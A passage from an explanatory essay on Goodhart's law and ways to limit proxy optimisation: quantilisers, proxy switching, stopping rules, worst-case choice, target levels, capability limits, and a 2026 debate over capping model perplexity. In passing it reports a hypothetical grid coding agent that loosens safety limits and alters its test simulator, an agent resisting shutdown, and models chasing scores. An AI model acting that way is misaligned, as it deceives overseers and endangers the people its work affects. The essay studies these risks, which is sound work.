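Repeated choices weaken the protection further. A quantiliser that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. Ordinary traders who made as many choices would have a 1 per cent chance. The protection is weaker still if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes five, and an ordinary trader would take each one 1 per cent of the time, and so all five one time in 10 billion. If the proxy ranks each of those steps in the top 1 per cent, the quantiliser will take all five every time.

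The designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once, to whole plans, rather than at every step. The factor of 100 then applies to the whole plan, but most of the benefit disappears. If a plan consists of 100 independent steps whose scores follow bell curves, choosing each step from the top 1 per cent raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations per step, while choosing the whole plan from the top 1 per cent raises it by only 0.27.

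Quantilisers help both when the measure of a good is faulty and when the good itself is underdetermined. The limit on expected harm holds in both cases, and in the second it holds for every reading of the good on which ordinary behaviour is safe. A quantiliser choosing among the dinners that restaurants normally serve might pick the stew or the tasting menu, but would hardly ever pick the two-day meal of 200 courses. It does not determine whether the stew or the tasting menu is better.

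### Changing the proxy along the way

Optimising any fixed proxy that omits a feature eventually drives that feature to its minimum, so perhaps the proxy should change over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved both this theorem and that switching proxies can lead to the best feasible state. As Neth explains, their method depends on each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility a small amount of extra resources would add if spent on that feature. At each point, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity. The optimiser moves resources between these features and keeps the others constant, and the proxy changes as the sensitivities change.

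Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty plus knowledge, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 22, where x, y and z are the respective amounts of each and can't be negative. Society starts with 4 units of happiness, 2 of beauty and 1 of knowledge.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | Knowledge | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| After maximising happiness plus knowledge | 3.39 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 6.78 |
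| After the first stage of switching | 3.81 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.81 |
| After all the switching | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 8.62 |

At the start, a little extra spending on knowledge adds eight times as much utility as the same spending on happiness. The first proxy is therefore happiness plus knowledge. Somebody who pursued it to the end would sacrifice all the beauty and finish slightly worse off than at the start. Under the switching method, beauty stays at 2 while knowledge catches up with it. The proxy then alternates, and resources move from happiness to beauty and knowledge until all three are equal, which is the best feasible state.

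Neth objects that the method needs information that people lack, which is why they used a proxy. Every feature may have to enter the proxy at some point, so somebody must be able to measure them all. Calculating the sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. The optimiser must hold the omitted features constant, which is difficult if it cannot measure them. Finally, the proof assumes Compactness, which excludes every utility function with a worst possible value.

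These objections are serious, but Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy sometimes prevents failure. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of chatbot training do something similar without knowing any sensitivities. The theorem applies only when the good is definite and the measure of it is faulty. People who disagree about how much beauty counts compared with happiness will calculate different sensitivities and switch to different proxies.

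### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also discusses a less demanding method called "chill optimization". An optimiser builds the best proxy they can and pursues it while watching whether things in general are getting better or worse. If things start to get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They only need to be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, not to measure it or any feature the proxy omits.

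In the earlier example with only happiness and beauty, pursuing happiness first raised true utility from 6.00 to 6.58 and then lowered it. Someone who noticed the first fall at once could go back to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If they noticed it one step late, true utility would already be 5.17, below where it started, and the lost beauty might be hard to restore.

The method does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since true utility may fall from the first step. Neth's main worry is that people often can't tell whether true utility is rising or falling. The effects may come late, and a decline may have a cause unrelated to the optimisation, such as a natural disaster. For example, researchers still disagree about whether quality fell after Australia introduced payments for publications.

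The warning to stop should also come from something other than the proxy. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update partly with the same thumbs-up ratings it had used in training, and the tests gave no reason to stop. The company was still able to withdraw the update soon after release, but stopping late might not be possible with a more capable system. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Governments that notice a policy is failing may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with it.

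Stopping rules mainly address a faulty measure. They also work when the good itself is underdetermined, as long as things are getting worse on every plausible reading of it. But if happiness rises while people's sense of meaning falls, whether to stop depends on which reading one accepts.

### Choosing by the worst score

When several readings of a good are plausible, a cautious chooser can score each option on every reading and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Any weighted average of that option's scores is at least as high as its lowest score, so the chooser is guaranteed that minimum without having to decide how much weight each reading deserves.

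The meals from earlier show how this works and what its main difficulty is. The last column halves every comfort score, as if the chooser had measured comfort on a shorter scale.

| Meal | Novelty | Comfort | Worst score | Worst score with comfort halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold pizza | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tasting menu | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stew | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 courses | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

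The two-day meal comes last on either scale. But the tasting menu wins on the first and the stew on the second, though the food is the same. To use the rule, we have to say how much novelty is equivalent to a given amount of comfort, and people who are unsure how to weight the two standards probably can't.

One possible solution is to rescale each standard so that the pizza scores 0 and the best available meal scores 1. The tasting menu then wins, by 0.33 to 0.25. But if somebody offers a new dish that scores 12 for comfort and only 2 for novelty, the comfort scale stretches, the menu's worst score falls to 0.22, and the stew wins. The new dish has changed the choice between the other two even though nobody would choose it. Requiring only that a meal be better than the pizza by every standard avoids this problem, because it uses rankings and not amounts, but both the stew and the menu meet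 that requirement.

Leaving out an important reading removes the protection it would have given, and including a single absurd one can rule out every good option. Neth notes that machine learning developers sometimes use a set of proxies and require a system to do well on all of them. This helps with a faulty measure if the proxies make different mistakes, but not with a feature that none of them can measure or with shared biases, such as those common to reward models built on the same language model.

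Choosing by the worst score therefore mostly addresses an underdetermined good. It rules out options that are terrible on some reading of that good, which may be enough when the readings disagree most about the extremes.

### Aiming for a target level

People choosing a restaurant usually stop looking when they find one that meets their idea of a good dinner, rather than searching for the best possible one. A chooser can treat a proxy the same way, by setting a target and accepting any option that reaches it.

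Accepting any option that reaches a target guarantees very little on its own, because extreme options can qualify as well as moderate ones. The danger depends on how the chooser picks among the qualifying options. If it picks at random according to a base distribution, it is a quantiliser whose *q* is the share of ordinary options that reach the target. If one ordinary plan in 100 reaches the target, the risk of disaster is at most 100 times that of picking an ordinary plan at random. If only one in a million does, the limit rises to a million times, which is almost no protection.

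The chooser can also set an upper limit and reject any score above it as implausibly good. In the example with 1,000 charities, those with estimates between 9 and 10 are worth 9.5 on average, because all five faulty estimates are above 100. Someone who knows roughly what a very good charity achieves can avoid the largest errors without checking any estimate. But if a few charities really are hundreds of times better than the rest, the limit excludes them.

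A system with a limited goal, such as making a few trillion paperclips and no more, can still go to extremes because it can never be completely sure of succeeding. If it maximises its chance of success, it may try to stop people from interfering, since they could shut it down. Setting a target for the probability of success as well, such as 99 per cent, would remove this reason to go further, but only if some acceptable plan reaches 99 per cent.

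A target can help with both kinds of good if it lies in a range where the proxy is reliable and the plausible readings agree. But any value beyond the target is lost. This hardly matters for dinner, but on a view of the future where value never levels off, stopping at common-sense utopia would give up almost all the possible value.

### Limiting what the system can do

The methods described so far restrict how a system uses its abilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for limiting the abilities themselves. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an enormous amount of information.

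In the model, a designer cares about outcomes, and a true reward between −1 and 1 measures how good each outcome is. The designer can't write this reward down, so they give the agent a proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist" because it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

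The definition of catastrophe relies on two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average result of acting without any information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there.
- The primordial value is the best average result of fully optimising an objective that contains no information about the true reward. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the whole world into something worthless.

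Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines. An agent that causes a catastrophe therefore does worse than one that does nothing useful. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would have trouble getting any change accepted, so it could do little harm.

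The theorem gives a lower limit on the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments and taken for whichever outcome makes it largest. *D* is a KL divergence that roughly reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. It compares a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and a coin that does so with a probability slightly above the primordial value. (The exact figure is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it averages.)

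A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and only one outcome in 1,000 will be attainable. We can sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups. After the designer has fixed the proxy, a lottery makes one group attainable, and the agent chooses whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group will win, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of most of the groups. This takes about *D* bits per group on average, so the total is at least 1,000 × *D*.

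With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a figure of 0.001 for the second coin, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent would require far more information. Each of its outcomes is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

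That estimate may be too high, since identifying some safe outcome can take much less information than describing one exactly. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying one takes only about 10 bits, however long its full description is. The terabyte figure is realistic only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible records. They may be, because most random data are meaningless.

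The more important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict any other. This is close to assuming the disputed step in Carlsmith's version of the argument that value is fragile, which is that the correlation between slightly wrong values and true ones disappears across a large range of outcomes. People's preferences are much more regular than this. For example, someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday probably doesn't want one on Tuesday either.

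Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes belong to known groups and everything in a group has the same reward. The formula stays the same except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in the group. They argue that grouping might make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If everything in a group is attainable together or not at all, *p* doesn't change. But suppose a group contains 10 billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. At least one of them almost certainly will be, so *p* is close to 1 and the multiplier nearly disappears. "The lights stay on" seems to describe a large group of this kind. The theorem gives precise conditions under which a fixed objective leads to catastrophe, but how often real tasks meet them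 is an open question.

A second result, which the researchers call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a less capable agent that incurs a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit will do better than the contemporary value when optimised at some level of pressure. The only condition is that the best uninformed courses of action sometimes differ in how well they turn out. At very low pressure, the change in true reward is proportional to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across those courses of action. A proxy with even a little correct information can therefore help if the agent follows it only slightly.

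The result shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or how large the improvement will be. With almost no information, the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capability also limits how much good it can do, and they suggest updating the objective while the system runs. The designer could correct the agent as it acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure about. Their theorem doesn't apply to such a system, because its objective isn't fixed.

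The model assumes that every outcome has a true reward, so formally it concerns a faulty measure of that reward. Limiting capability could also help when the good itself is underdetermined, since a weaker system is less able to reach the strange outcomes on which different readings of the good disagree.

### A cap on perplexity

Developers who agree to limit capability need a way to measure it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity after the first stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict text. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity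 until they could better understand and monitor AI systems.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It proposes limits that can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it.

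The cap would turn a proxy for capability into a target. Companies would still want the most capable models they could build, so they would look for ways to add capability without lowering perplexity. The more they succeeded, the more the measure would understate what their models could do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index.

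| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that period therefore came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure would be more informative about the newest models than about those in the table.

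According to IT之家, Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law and warned that developers could manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an obvious way to do so. A company could train an extremely capable model that never produced the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to divide text into different units, or to train models on something other than predicting the next unit.

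Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended goals if the rewards are faulty. Limiting one kind of optimisation could thus increase another that is more exposed to Goodhart's law. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a store of unused improvements that somebody could steal or a company could apply all at once if the limit ended.

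Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support even a simple perplexity cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would delay progress and the parties could amend the standard as they discovered loopholes. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a cap that also restricted research into more efficient training. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

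Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests on fully trained models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model to help develop its successor. This proposal is closer to OpenAI's position than the argument about perplexity suggests, because OpenAI did not propose using perplexity alone.

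More measures would make cheating harder, but capability tests are proxies too. Neth argues that when an AI system passes a test of intelligence without being intelligent in the way people meant, changing the test is a reasonable way to update an imperfect proxy, even if it looks like moving the goalposts. A limit on capability would need similar revisions. It could reduce the harm from both faulty measures and underdetermined goods, because it would apply whatever the system's goal. But capability is also partly underdetermined. One model may be better at mathematics and another at persuading people, and companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about which model is more capable.
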